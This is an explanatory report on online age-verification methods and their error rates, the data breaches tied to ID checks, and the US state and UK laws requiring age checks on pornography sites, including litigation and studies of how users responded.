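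A card check requires less information. The user enters card details and the payment company confirms that the account is real. This does not establish a date of birth, so the method works only where banks refuse that type of card to minors, as British banks do with credit cards. American parents can add a child to their credit card account, and a child can copy the number from a parent's card. The site may receive a billing name and address, and the bank may have a record of the visit. The "transactional data" that Texas accepts, such as mortgage records, has a similar weakness, because a child may know enough about a parent to match the parent's records.

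### Faces and habits

Estimating age from a face requires only a selfie. Software trained on many faces of known age estimates how old the person is without identifying them. It can do this without storing the picture, but a user cannot confirm that the operator deleted it. The simplest way to cheat is to have somebody older look into the camera. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also found that estimates for a single face can differ by a few years from one video frame to the next, so a child with unlimited attempts may eventually pass.

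Other systems infer age from behaviour, such as when and how someone uses an account. The user provides no new information, but the company has to analyse everyone's habits, including adults'. The method also needs a history of use, so it suits a social network or chatbot with accounts much better than a pornography site with anonymous visitors. A child can get past it by using an adult's account.

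### Signals and proofs from the phone

With an age signal, an app gets the user's age bracket from the phone. Whoever sets up the phone enters a date of birth, and the operating system or app store converts it to a bracket, such as 13 to 15 or 18 and over, which apps can request. The app receives no identity document, and the family gives the date once instead of to every service. But unless the store checked the date, the bracket is only as accurate as what somebody typed. A twelve-year-old using a parent's tablet also gets the parent's bracket.

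A cryptographic proof can give a site better evidence while revealing less. A government office that already knows the holder's age puts a digital ID on the phone and signs it with a secret key. When a site asks for proof of age, the phone computes a proof that it holds an ID with a valid signature and a birth date at least 18 years ago. The site checks the proof against the office's public key. It learns that the phone holds such an ID, but not the name, birth date or signature on it. The signature is hidden because it is the same every time, so sites that saw it could combine their records and track one person across the web. The government office does not have to learn about the visit either.

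This privacy makes it harder to notice one adult producing proofs for many children, because nobody can link one proof to another. The proof shows only that the phone holds an adult's ID, so the phone's lock has to keep children from using that ID. The method also depends on a government issuing such IDs.

All of these methods also fail against a child who uses a virtual private network to appear to be somewhere else, or who moves to a site that ignores the law.

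### How far off a face estimate is

NIST runs the best-known public test of face estimation. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on photographs of people whose ages it knows. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) began with six algorithms and about eleven million photographs from visa applications, immigration offices, border crossings and arrests. On the visa photographs, the best algorithm was off by 3.1 years on average, compared with 4.3 years for the best one in 2014.

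The size of the error depends on the algorithm, the picture and the face. In an August 2025 update, an algorithm from the company Cognitec was off by 2.4 years on average for arrest photographs of people aged 18 to 24, and by 3.1 years for border photographs. One from the Czech Technical University was off by 3.5 years for the arrest photographs and 3.3 years for the border photographs. Accuracy also varied with sex, region of birth and age, and no algorithm was best in every case.

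Hanaoka and colleagues did not test disguises or make-up, so their figures describe people who are not trying to look older. They also did not test live sessions in which a person can pose again. They warn that average error is the wrong measure for an age limit, because it does not show how many children the software takes for much older people.

### Buffer ages

British shops that sell alcohol often follow a policy called Challenge 25. The legal age is 18, but the cashier asks for identification from anyone who looks under 25. Face estimation can use the same buffer, letting in anyone whose estimated age is 25 or more and sending everyone else to a second check, such as an identity document.

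A simplified calculation shows why a service would want a buffer. Suppose the software's guesses form a bell curve around a person's true age, with a standard deviation of 4 years and therefore an average error of about 3.2 years. The table shows the share of people at each age who would get in on the face estimate alone.

| True age | Estimate must reach 18 | Estimate must reach 25 |
|---|---|---|
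| 14 | 16% | 0.3% |
| 17 | 40% | 2% |
| 20 | 69% | 11% |
| 25 | 96% | 50% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 89% |

Without a buffer, the software would admit 40 per cent of 17-year-olds, making it nearly useless for the group most likely to try to get in. With a buffer, it admits about 2 per cent of them but sends nearly nine in ten 20-year-olds and half of 25-year-olds to the second check. Real errors do not follow a bell curve exactly, since an algorithm may consistently overestimate the ages of some groups.

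NIST defines the false positive rate at a given challenge age as the share of people below the limit whose estimated age reaches the challenge age. For the Challenge 25 test, the people below the limit are aged 14 to 17. The first six algorithms NIST tested had rates between 4.7 and 35.3 per cent on immigration-office photographs, according to *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*, in the trade publication Biometric Update. By May 15, 2026, the best algorithm's rate was 1.7 per cent, plus or minus one percentage point, according to the same outlet's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. That is good progress, though buyers who choose a weaker algorithm will not benefit from it.

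Lower age limits are harder to check. In October 2024 an algorithm from Yoti, a British company, had the lowest average error in NIST's test for ages 13 to 16, at 1.88 years. It still correctly identified only 57 per cent of the children in that group, and it judged 8.3 per cent of children aged 8 to 12 to be older than 12, according to Biometric Update's *Yoti trumpets NIST age estimation results and testing plans*. A buffer is also less useful here, because it relies on a second check, such as a driving licence, which most 14-year-olds don't have.

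### Australia's trial

Australia had to face this problem because it was planning to ban under-16s from social media. The Albanese Government reported that an independent trial had assessed more than 60 technologies from 48 vendors, including one approach that estimates age from hand movements. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A* (2025) gives as its main finding that age assurance can work "privately, efficiently and effectively", although no single method suits every setting. The Scheme is a British company that certifies age-check products, so it has some interest in the sector's success.

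Critics said the headlines were more positive than the evidence. John Pane, chair of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia, resigned from the trial's advisory board in August 2025 over its preliminary report and press release. His group wrote in *Age Assurance Technology Trial Final Report released* that evidence contradicted some of the preliminary report's claims. The Free Speech Union of Australia, a campaign group, accused the trial of recommending a system that would misjudge more than 40 per cent of 10-year-olds as over 16.

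The organisers had presented the results as a study of what is possible, not as a recommendation of particular products. Biometric Update's *Age assurance tech trial highlights providers for verification, estimation* notes that they also acknowledged problems at a threshold of 13. The campaign group is therefore probably unfair to call the study a recommendation. But if the group's figure is right, "effectively" overstates how well at least one of the products works, and a legislator who read only the headlines would not have known that.

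### What the error rates mean for a million users

Error rates are easy to misread when one group is much larger than the other. A hypothetical service has 1,000,000 users, 10 per cent of them minors. Its age check wrongly passes 5 per cent of the minors as adults and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the adults as minors.

Of the 100,000 minors, the system flags 95,000 and misses 5,000. It also wrongly flags 90,000 of the 900,000 adults. Although the system is right about 95 per cent of minors and 90 per cent of adults, about 49 per cent of the 185,000 flagged accounts belong to adults, because there are nine times as many adults as minors.

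| Minors wrongly passed | Adults wrongly flagged | Minors missed | Adults flagged | Adults as a share of everyone flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 5,000 | 90,000 | 49% |
| 2.5% | 10% | 2,500 | 90,000 | 48% |
| 5% | 2% | 5,000 | 18,000 | 16% |
| 1% | 30% | 1,000 | 270,000 | 73% |
| 20% | 2% | 20,000 | 18,000 | 18% |

The check in the second row misses half as many children as the one in the first, but adults make up almost the same share of the people it flags. Only a lower error rate for adults changes that share much, as in the third row. A company might get the results in the last two rows from one system by making it stricter or looser. The strict setting misses only 1,000 children but inconveniences 270,000 adults, and the loose one misses 20,000 children.

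With the same technology, a service with a smaller share of minors will wrongly flag more adults for each minor it finds. If only 2 per cent of the million users were minors, the original error rates would flag 98,000 adults and 19,000 minors, so 84 per cent of those flagged would be adults.

Flagged users can usually appeal, but appeals produce errors too. If all 95,000 flagged minors tried a second check that wrongly passed 5 per cent of them, another 4,750 would get through, nearly doubling the number of missed minors to 9,750.

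### Age prediction in chatbots

OpenAI started rolling out age prediction in ChatGPT in January 2026. The model uses signals such as when someone uses the service, how long the account has been active and the age the user gave at sign-up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT*. Accounts it classifies as under 18 get extra protections, which reduce exposure to graphic violence and sexual, romantic or violent role play, among other things, according to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction*. An adult can have the protections removed by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

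OpenAI can update its prediction of a user's age and move the account from the adult version of ChatGPT to the teenage one, according to its help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* reports that OpenAI had also said it might ask some users for an identity document, and called this "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one.

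Mistaking an adult for a minor does less harm on ChatGPT than on a pornography site, because ChatGPT keeps working with some material removed, while a pornography site shuts out a visitor who fails the check. That makes it easier for a chatbot company to choose a strict setting. But with 100 million users, the rates in the first row of the table would flag nine million adults as minors.

Outsiders would need both error rates to judge such a system, but the rate at which it mistakes children for adults is much harder to measure. Adults who are wrongly flagged have a reason to complain, so the company can count at least some of them, while children who pass as adults have no reason to report the mistake. Measuring how many children the system misses would take a sample of users whose ages somebody had checked independently, as NIST has for its photographs.

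Press reports do not supply the missing error rate. Android Authority's *ChatGPT is rolling out YouTube-style age prediction* (2026) describes "countless" adult accounts wrongly flagged by a similar system at YouTube, which is good evidence that the problem exists but does not show how common it is.

### What the checks leave behind

A flagged adult who appeals has to prove his age, and the proof may then sit in a customer-service system. In 2025, attackers broke into the systems of 5CA, a contractor that handled some customer support for Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers. 5CA had pictures of users' identity documents because it used them to review age-related appeals. Discord reported in *Update on a Security Incident Involving Third-Party Customer Service* (2025) that the documents of about 70,000 users may have leaked.

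Dissent (2025) reported in *Discord Confirms 70,000 Government IDs Exposed in Third-Party Breach* that the attackers claimed to have more than 2.1 million government IDs. Discord told The Record, a cybersecurity news site, that the numbers were false and part of an extortion attempt. The attackers had a motive to inflate the figure, and Discord had a motive to keep it low.

A much larger leak came to light on September 1, 2026, when Krebs on Security (2026), the journalist Brian Krebs's site, reported that a criminal service called Nexus was selling scans of more than 153 million American and Canadian driving licences. A blank search on Nexus returned about 11.5 million pages of about 15 results each, or roughly 172 million records, which fits the sellers' claim to have more than 170 million documents of all kinds.

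Krebs found his own licence there, with a timestamp from June 2025, and then searched for friends and relatives with their permission. All nine whose licences turned up had travelled on or near the dates on their scans. Several had rented cars from Hertz, and a security researcher traced his scan to a cannabis dispensary in Las Vegas. Both businesses pointed to IDScan.net, a Louisiana company that checks identity documents for shops, car-rental firms and others.

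IDScan confirmed the break-in on September 4 in a website notice that instructed search engines not to list it, according to *IDScan confirms breach after hackers offer 153 million driver's license scans* (Smalley, 2026). The company says the intrusion lasted from April to September 2026. Krebs's scan was from June 2025, so either the thieves got in before April 2026, as they claimed, or IDScan had kept a record of one car rental for about ten months.

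The number of victims is uncertain. *IDScan confirms hackers stole millions of driver's licenses during data breach* (Whittaker, 2026) first reported that IDScan had told the Illinois attorney general that preliminary estimates suggested 13 to 15 million people. The sellers' figure of 153 million is a count of scans, and one person may have several. But IDScan did not explain how it reached its estimate and had not seen the whole collection.

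Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, concluded in *Hackers Had A Live Feed Of Every ID This Verification Company Scanned* (2026) that "There is no safe age verification". The breach supports a narrower claim about checks that scan IDs. The scans that Krebs could trace came from rental counters and a dispensary, not websites, and only the dispensary was obviously scanning IDs to check age. An age estimate from a face image that the operator deletes at once, or a cryptographic proof of age, would have left no licence to steal. But services that use these methods often ask for ID documents when the methods fail, as Discord did.

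Firms largely decide for themselves how much data they keep. Krebs (2026), in *Lawmakers Probe Data Security at ID Verification Firms*, reports that IDScan kept every record by default, and that customers on its cheapest plan could not change this. In September 2026, The Industry Group, which tracks such vendors, reviewed 26 of them and found that ten published nothing about how long they keep images of identity documents. In November, members of Congress from both parties questioned IDScan and four other firms about their practices. One of the four was Persona, which handles ChatGPT's appeals, although the breach was only at IDScan.

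Few laws settle whether a business may keep the evidence from an age check. Illinois makes dispensaries scan every customer's identity document but sets no limit on keeping the image. Texas sets a one-year deadline for destroying biometric identifiers, which include measurements of a face but not a photograph of a licence. Arizona's age-check law for adult websites does forbid keeping the evidence.

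Stolen scans can also make later checks less reliable. The files on Krebs's licence included infrared and ultraviolet images, which record security features that document readers look for. Experts told him that a forger could use such images as a template for licences that pass automated checks.

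## State pornography laws in operation

Texas's H.B. 1181 reached the Supreme Court, but Louisiana had passed the first law of its kind in June 2022. Louisiana's law, written by Republican state representative Laurie Schlegel, took effect on January 1, 2023, with the one-third threshold and the kinds of age proof that Texas later adopted. It lets individuals sue a site for damages if the site does not check ages. Most of the states that followed copied Louisiana's text closely.

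At least 27 states had laws requiring pornography sites to check visitors' ages by September 2026, according to *State laws for adult content* (2026), a list kept by the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), the trade body for companies that sell the checks. The Free Speech Coalition, which opposes the laws, gives the same number in its *Frequently Asked Questions About Age Verification* (2026). *How Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton Will Change Tech Policy* (Mithani, 2025) reports that 24 states had already acted by July 2025. Nearly all the legislatures therefore voted before they knew whether the Supreme Court would accept these laws. In Minnesota, a vote to revive a stalled bill failed in a 67–67 tie.

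Most state laws use the one-third threshold without specifying what to count, and the Free Speech Coalition expects that a court will have to choose between bytes, images, pages and video files. Kansas sets a lower, more exact threshold. Its law applies if harmful material appears on at least 25 per cent of the pages that people view on a site in a month. South Dakota has no threshold and covers any site that regularly offers such material, which could include social networks. Florida requires sites to offer at least one anonymous way to prove age. Tennessee and South Dakota treat a failure to check ages as a felony.

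### Who may sue

A legislature can let private people sue a site for damages or have the attorney general ask a court for fines and orders. Some states do both. The choice mattered a great deal to anyone who wanted to challenge a law early.

A website that objects to a law would rather challenge it in advance than break it and wait to be sued. It normally cannot sue the state itself in federal court, because the Eleventh Amendment gives states immunity. Websites usually rely instead on *Ex parte Young*, a 1908 Supreme Court decision that allows a suit against the official who would enforce the law. The judge can then order that official not to enforce it. But if only private people enforce the law, there is no such official, and a judge cannot issue an order against every parent who might sue.

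The Free Speech Coalition ran into this problem in Utah, whose 2023 law relied on private suits. It sued the state's attorney general and its commissioner of public safety. The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, ruled against the coalition in *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Anderson* (2024). The attorney general had a general duty to enforce Utah's laws, but under the 1908 decision that was not enough, since otherwise anyone could test any statute by suing the attorney general. The coalition sued the commissioner because he ran the state's mobile driving-licence programme, which might someday let people prove their age online. The court found that the programme could not do so yet, and that people could sue under the law whether or not it existed. One judge dissented.

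Texas had made this design famous with its 2021 abortion law, which also left enforcement to private suits. The Supreme Court let a challenge to that law proceed against medical licensing officials because they had separate powers to punish people who broke it. The Tenth Circuit found no comparable power in Utah.

Susie Morgan, a federal judge in New Orleans, dismissed a challenge to Louisiana's law in October 2023 for similar reasons. She said that an injunction against the three officials named in the suit would not stop anyone else from suing a website, according to Newsday's *Judge tosses challenge to Louisiana's age verification law aimed at porn websites*. Neither court decided whether the law was constitutional. A site could still raise the First Amendment once somebody sued it, but it would then be paying for a defence, which the Free Speech Coalition warns its members can quickly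 cost six figures. Publishers had faced much the same problem with COPA's affirmative defence.

In Texas the attorney general enforces the law, so the challengers had someone to sue. They won an order blocking it on August 31, 2023, four weeks after losing in Utah, according to Bloomberg Law's *Porn Industry Group Loses Challenge to Louisiana Age-Check Law*. The Fifth Circuit soon lifted the order, but the case continued, which is largely why the Supreme Court ruled on the Texas law rather than Louisiana's older one.

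Private enforcement protects a law from early challenges, but it works poorly against foreign websites. According to McGrady's *Federal Court Dismisses NCOSE AV Lawsuit Filed in Kansas* (2026), a federal judge dismissed a Kansas suit brought on behalf of a minor in June 2026 because the court had no jurisdiction over the foreign company that ran the site. Louisiana did not rely on private suits for long. Since August 2023, its attorney general has been able to give a site 30 days to comply and then seek $5,000 a day, or $10,000 if the violation is knowing.

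### Sites that left, paid or ignored the law

Pornhub, the largest pornography site, chose to comply with Louisiana's age-check law. The state already offered residents a digital ID on their phones, and the site learned only that a visitor was over 18. Aylo, which owns Pornhub, says the site's traffic in Louisiana fell by about 80 per cent.

Pornhub checked ages in Louisiana, but when Utah's law took effect in May 2023, it blocked everyone in the state, including adults. It has done the same in almost every state where an age-check law has since taken effect. By June 2026, the only states with such laws where it remained open were Louisiana and Ohio, and it argued that the wording of Ohio's law did not cover it. The company blames technical and privacy problems for the blocks. Losing most of its Louisiana visitors probably also convinced it that checking ages would not save much of its business.

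Adults have thus lost more than the Supreme Court considered in *Paxton*, where it called the burden of proving their age incidental. In most states with these laws, an adult with a valid licence has no way to show it to Pornhub. The states can reply that this was the company's choice, and Texas seems content with it. When Ken Paxton, the state attorney general named in the Supreme Court case, sued the operators of Chaturbate and xHamster, he said that companies that would not comply "should leave Texas" (Texas Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ken Paxton Sues Two More Pornography Companies*).

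Paxton had already sued Aylo in February 2024. Bloomberg Law's *Pornhub Owner Sued for $1.6 Million on Texas Age Check Claims* (2024) describes the $1.6 million as a running total. It matches the maximum penalty of $10,000 a day for the roughly 160 days since the law had taken effect. Pornhub then closed its site in Texas. Chaturbate's operator, Multi Media, settled in April 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. Bloomberg Law's *Porn Site Must Pay Texas $675,000 Fine Over Age-Check Failure* (2024) reports that the company added an age check and agreed to pay $675,000 within 30 days. The payment equals about 68 days of the maximum penalty.

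Enforcement is harder when a company ignores the court. In 2024 Texas sued Kick Online Entertainment, whose site McGrady (2026) identifies as Motherless.com in *Texas AG 'Locks' Motherless.com Domain Over AV Non-Compliance*. The company did not answer the suit and then ignored the default judgment against it. In the summer of 2026 a Travis County judge ordered the company that runs the registry for the site's address to lock that address until Kick Online posts a $9.14 million bond and starts checking ages, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas court orders porn site to pay $9M bond to unlock domain* (2026). A registry keeps the master list of web addresses with a particular ending, such as .com, so Texas can act through the registry without reaching the site's owner. This may be the most important enforcement step so far, but the bond is not a collected fine, and a site can reopen under another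 address.

XVideos and XNXX, the two largest sites after Pornhub, share a Czech owner and did not introduce age checks to comply with the American state laws. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, suggest that the sites were counting on how hard it is for a state to sue a foreign company. Pornhub is also foreign, based in Canada, but it had more to lose because it is much better known and had already been through a scandal over child abuse videos. Florida has since sued XVideos and XNXX. Its law allows penalties of up to $50,000 for each user a site fails to screen, according to Daily Citizen's *Florida Sues Porn Companies for Violating Age-Verification Law*, an article from the Christian group Focus on the Family.

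### What users searched for

One very large site was gone and its main rival was still open, which gave researchers a good natural experiment. *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2025) used Google Trends data from January 2022 to October 2024. Google Trends scores a search term's popularity in each state from 0 to 100, where 100 is the term's busiest week.

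It is hard to know what would have happened without the law. Lang and colleagues estimated this with a method called synthetic control. In its simplest form, the researcher takes a weighted average of searches in states without a law, choosing the weights that best reproduce, say, Louisiana's searches before 2023. If the average tracks Louisiana's searches until the law starts and the two then diverge, the gap is the estimated effect. To cover many states with different start dates, Lang and colleagues used a more flexible statistical model built on the same idea.

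The researchers also registered their hypotheses and main analysis in advance, which made it harder to pick a method because it produced a striking result. They had already looked at Louisiana's data, so it could inform the hypotheses but not test them independently. The later states provided a better test. The researchers then repeated the analysis with other reasonable methods, producing 3,200 estimates, and the results held up.

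Over the three months after a law took effect, searches for Pornhub were 51 per cent lower than the model predicted. Searches for XVideos were 48.1 per cent higher than predicted, those for "VPN" 23.6 per cent higher and those for "porn" 4.3 per cent higher. The version published in 2026 has the same main figures.

The 51 percent drop and 48 percent rise in searches do not show that almost everyone moved to XVideos, because Google scales each term separately and the percentages have different bases. Searches are also not the same as visits, although Lang and colleagues found that searches for both sites closely tracked estimates of actual traffic, with correlations of 0.81 and 0.84. They think total viewing probably fell, but their data cannot confirm it.

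Google also locates searches by the user's internet address. If a Texan searches for Pornhub through a virtual private network, Google may count the search in another state or country. Some of the 51 per cent fall therefore likely came from people who kept watching Pornhub.

George Ford of the Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, used the same kind of data in 2025 to compare the weeks before and after each law took effect. Searches for "VPN" rose by 47 per cent in the first week and stayed elevated for about 20 weeks. His figure is higher than that of Lang and colleagues partly because it covers only the first week, while theirs is an average over three months.

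### What users watched

Brown and colleagues avoided several of these problems because they had records of individual browsing. Comscore, a media-measurement company, pays or otherwise rewards people for installing software that logs the sites they visit. It knows where they live from their registration, so a panel member in Texas still counts as a Texan while using a VPN. The data covered about 550,000 users from 2022 to the end of 2024. Brown and colleagues compared the change in browsing in states where the sites imposed restrictions with the change over the same period in states where they had not. The table shows what happened to every 100 hours that people had spent on the top 25 adult sites.

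| What happened to the time | Hours |
|---|---|
| Stayed on sites that never restricted access | 50 |
| Stayed on restricted sites, apparently through VPNs | 30 |
| Moved from restricted to unrestricted sites | 10 |
| No longer spent on adult sites | 10 |

Total viewing therefore fell by about 10 per cent. Half of the market ignored the law, so the change at the sites that complied may be more informative. Of the 50 hours spent on those sites, 30 continued, 10 moved to competitors and 10 disappeared. Viewing on the restricted sites thus fell by 40 per cent, less than searches for Pornhub did, as one would expect if Google's data miss VPN users.

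The 30-hour figure is an inference, since Comscore does not record whether a VPN is on. Brown and colleagues saw people in restricted states still spending time on blocked sites and concluded that they must have disguised their location. But Comscore's market areas sometimes cross state lines, and Brown and colleagues assigned each area to the state with most of its population, so a few people in unrestricted states could have been counted as VPN users.

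The panel also misses private browsing, and 87 per cent of its devices are desktop computers, although people mostly watch pornography on phones. The average device spent only 4.5 minutes a week on adult sites, which must be lower than the average for the whole population. These gaps do not necessarily bias the comparison between states, but they make it risky to apply the exact split to everyone. The data end before *Paxton* and before Florida sued the sites that had ignored its law.

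Brown and colleagues summarise two other recent studies. Spencer (2025), also using Google Trends, found the same shift from compliant sites to their competitors. Agarwal and colleagues (2026) used traffic estimates for 24 sites in five states with laws and ten without, and found the same shift and an overall drop in visits. The studies agree on the direction of every main effect. The estimated size of the overall drop depends mostly on data from the Comscore panel.

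### Britain after July 2025

Britain's Online Safety Act required pornography sites to check ages nationwide from July 25, 2025, and Pornhub at first complied instead of leaving. The traffic firm Similarweb estimated that daily visits to Pornhub fell by 47 per cent between July 24 and August 8. Visits to XVideos fell by about the same proportion, whereas in the United States it had gained from Pornhub's absence. Some smaller sites without checks gained visitors. The comparison suggests that users are much less likely to switch sites when the obvious alternative also requires proof of age.

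The Age Verification Providers Association, whose members sell age checks, said the industry was carrying out about five million additional checks a day in the first days. One person can account for several checks. Ofcom, the regulator, reported that daily VPN users rose from about 650,000 before the deadline to more than 1.4 million in mid-August, then fell to around 900,000 by November. As in America, visitors who use a VPN are missing from the national traffic figures, so the 47 per cent fall overstates how many people stopped watching.

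### What the figures say about children

None of these numbers measures whether the laws keep minors from viewing pornography, which is their purpose. Google Trends does not separate searches by age, and the Comscore panel includes only adults. The 10 percent drop in viewing time was therefore a drop in lawful viewing by adults, whom legislators said they did not intend to stop.

Researchers cannot answer the question from total traffic either. If minors account for 10 per cent of the visits to a site, a law that kept out every minor and no adults would cut visits by 10 per cent. A law that kept out no minors but led one adult in nine to give up would cut visits by the same amount, even though it had failed.

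Brown and colleagues argue that adults aged 18 to 24 are a useful guide to teenagers. That is reasonable for a 17-year-old with his own phone, but much less so for an 11-year-old, who may never have heard of a VPN and may have come across pornography by accident. In a 2023 survey by Robb and Mann, 40 per cent of boys and 24 per cent of girls aged 13 to 17 said they had deliberately watched pornography in the previous week. Asking the same questions in states with and without laws, before and after the laws took effect, would come much closer to measuring the effect on minors, even though teenagers do not always answer honestly.

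### Whether partial success is enough

Defenders of the laws do not have to show that the laws keep every child out. Under *Paxton*, a law can stand even if XVideos ignores it. Ford argues that intermediate scrutiny requires weighing a law's benefits against its burdens, and that if the two interests count equally, the law would have to deter minors more than adults by a ratio of over 25 to 1. But the majority in *Paxton* did no such calculation, and the threshold is Ford's, not the Court's.

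The practical argument for these laws is that extra steps put people off. A curious twelve-year-old who meets a blocked page may give up, even though a determined adult will install a VPN. The Comscore results support the general point, since some viewing disappeared even though XVideos was still easy to reach. They do not show that it is children who give up, and surveys that Ford cites suggest that minors use VPNs more than adults do.

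Critics add that the laws push users towards more dangerous sites. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful move to fringe sites outside the top 25, which is evidence against the more alarming versions of this claim. Users instead shifted time to large sites that were ignoring the law, where a teenager would still have met no age check.

Pornhub made the same complaint in a July 2026 letter to state officials, calling the laws "performative, ineffective, and unenforceable". *Pornhub challenges effectiveness of Texas age-verification rules* (FOX 26 Houston, 2026) reports the company's claim that nine of the top ten Google results for free adult content in Texas required no age check. Pornhub counted the results itself and has lost a lot of business to those competitors. It wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to turn on parental controls by default, which would also shift the work to them. A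 North Dakota law takes a similar approach by requiring phones and app stores to send websites an age signal. *Murrill* (Mckendry, 2026) reports that Louisiana's attorney general, Liz Murrill, rejected Pornhub's request and said her office would increase its scrutiny.

Utah tried to close the VPN gap with a law, effective in May 2026, that made sites responsible for minors in Utah even when a VPN made them appear to be elsewhere. Aylo sued. Because a state agency, the Department of Commerce, was enforcing the rules, the company did not face the obstacle that had defeated the Free Speech Coalition. On September 24 Judge David Barlow temporarily blocked the location provisions. He found that they "essentially" imposed strict liability for failing to work out where users were, according to KSL's *Judge temporarily blocks Utah's new age verification law in Pornhub lawsuit*. Aylo had argued that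 it would have to locate every user in the world to be sure that none was in Utah.

The ruling rested on the law's burden on interstate commerce, according to Fisher (2026) in *Utah location verification law for porn sites is blocked*. *Paxton* concerned free speech, so it gives a state little help with that objection. The law's sponsor, Senator Calvin Musselman, acknowledged that legislators might have gone too far and said he would consider changing it. In October the judge put the case on hold because the legislature may rewrite the provisions, according to Winslow (2026) in *Pornhub's lawsuit against Utah is on hold — for now*.

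## The United Kingdom: an abandoned age-check law, its replacement, and chatbots

Britain passed a national age-check law for pornography five years before Louisiana did. British judges cannot strike down an Act of Parliament (at most they can declare that it breaches human rights and leave Parliament to respond), so the law did not face the kind of challenge that ended COPA. But ministers postponed it repeatedly and abandoned it in October 2019, and its replacement did not apply to pornography sites until 2025. The replacement covers far more than pornography, but its drafters were mostly thinking of people who post things for one another, and a chatbot that talks to one user in private can fall outside it.

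### The 2017 law that never took effect

The Conservative Party promised in its 2015 manifesto to require age checks on every site that contained pornography. Part 3 of the Digital Economy Act 2017 covered only those who made pornography available to people in the UK on a commercial basis, and required them to ensure that under-18s could not normally reach it. The maximum fine was £250,000 or 5 per cent of turnover, whichever was greater. The regulator could also notify the payment companies and advertisers that dealt with an offending site, and could order internet providers to block it, which mattered because most of the big sites were abroad.

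Ministers gave the job to the British Board of Film Classification (BBFC), the private body that sets age ratings for films. It had long classified the pornographic videos sold in licensed sex shops, but it had never policed foreign websites or the handling of personal data.

The drafting had two weaknesses. Parliament left ministers to define "commercial basis", and their regulations exempted free sites on which pornography made up less than a third of the content, the same fraction that Louisiana later used. Twitter and Reddit carried a great deal of pornography but fell below the threshold, so a 14-year-old whom Pornhub turned away could have looked there instead. The Act also had no special rules about data from age checks. The BBFC designed a voluntary certificate for age-check firms that met strict privacy standards. Pornhub's owner, then called MindGeek, had built its own age-check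 system and planned to offer it to other sites, so the largest pornography company might have ended up running its competitors' age checks.

The government administered the law even worse. It wanted checks to begin in April 2018 but did not appoint the BBFC until that February, and the BBFC still had to write guidance for Parliament to approve. In March ministers postponed the start to the end of the year. Parliament approved the guidance in December 2018, and the government then set a firm date of July 15, 2019.

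On June 20, less than four weeks before that date, the culture secretary, Jeremy Wright, told the Commons that his department had failed to send the BBFC's guidance to the European Commission. An EU directive requires governments to send the Commission draft technical rules for online services, and normally to wait three months while the Commission and other member states comment. The guidance counted as such a rule because it set standards for age checks. The EU's Court of Justice had held in 1996 that a government cannot enforce an unnotified rule against anyone, so any pornography site could have used the mistake as a defence. Wright expected a delay of about six months.

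The government could have fixed the missed notification by sending the guidance to Brussels, so the mistake explains the delay but not the abandonment. Wright's successor, Nicky Morgan, was the fourth culture secretary since the Act passed. On October 16, 2019, she announced that the government would not bring Part 3 into force and would pursue the same aim through its wider plans for online harms. A white paper in April had proposed a general duty of care for internet platforms, including social networks. Because that duty could cover both Pornhub and Twitter, a separate scheme that covered only Pornhub was harder to defend. But ministers dropped a law that was nearly ready for one they had not yet drafted, and British pornography sites did not have to check ages until more than five years later.

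### What the Online Safety Act requires

The Online Safety Act became law on October 26, 2023, and made Ofcom, which already regulated broadcasting and telephones, the regulator for online safety. In *The Online Safety Act*, a House of Commons Library briefing, Woodhouse (2026) expects the Act to be fully in operation by mid-2027. The Act applies mainly to two kinds of service with links to the UK, wherever the company is based. User-to-user services, such as social networks, forums and dating apps, let people post or share things that other users can see. Search services include Google and Bing. The *Online Safety Act 2023* exempts some services, including those where users can exchange only emails or text messages.

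Like Section 230, the British Act does not make a service liable for each thing its users post. But it requires the company to assess how its service could cause harm and to run reasonable systems to prevent that harm. A single terrorist video on a site is not automatically a breach, but a company that never assessed the risk of such videos is breaking the law even if none has appeared.

The duties on illegal content, in force since March 2025, apply to every covered service, large or small. A company must assess the risk that people will use its service to commit listed offences, including terrorism, child sexual abuse and extreme pornography. It must then reduce that risk and take illegal material down quickly. Ofcom recommends measures in its codes of practice. Companies may use others, but Ofcom's *Open letter on reminding services of their duties under the OSA* (2026) explains that these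 must meet the safety duties equally well.

Further duties apply to services that children are likely to use. Only a company that checks ages can conclude that children cannot get in. Otherwise, a company whose service attracts, or is likely to attract, a significant number of children must assess the risks to them and act on material that is legal for adults. It must try to prevent children from seeing pornography and content that encourages suicide, self-harm or eating disorders. It must also protect the age groups at risk from bullying and violent content. User-to-user services that allow pornography have had to use age checks since July 25, 2025.

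The early draft of the Act would have missed many pornography sites, because a studio that posts its own films is neither a user-to-user service nor a search engine. After criticism from a parliamentary committee and children's charities, the government added a duty in 2022 for companies that publish pornography themselves. This duty became Part 5 of the Act, and Part 5 took effect on January 17, 2025. That day Ofcom wrote to hundreds of providers, which ran thousands of sites, to ask how they would comply, according to its *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025). Providers must ensure that children are "not normally able" to see the material, which is nearly the wording of the 2017 law.

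Under both parts, the age check must be "highly effective" at correctly determining whether a user is a child. Ofcom's criteria are technical accuracy, robustness against cheating, reliability and fairness. Checks of photo identity documents, credit cards and faces can qualify, but a box in which users declare that they are 18 does not. Ofcom chose not to set a maximum error rate, which lets the standard keep up with technology but means a site cannot know in advance how many 17-year-olds its face scanner may admit. In July 2026 Ofcom began investigating Bit Hive, which runs eporner.com, over concerns that one of the site's existing age-check methods may not be good enough.

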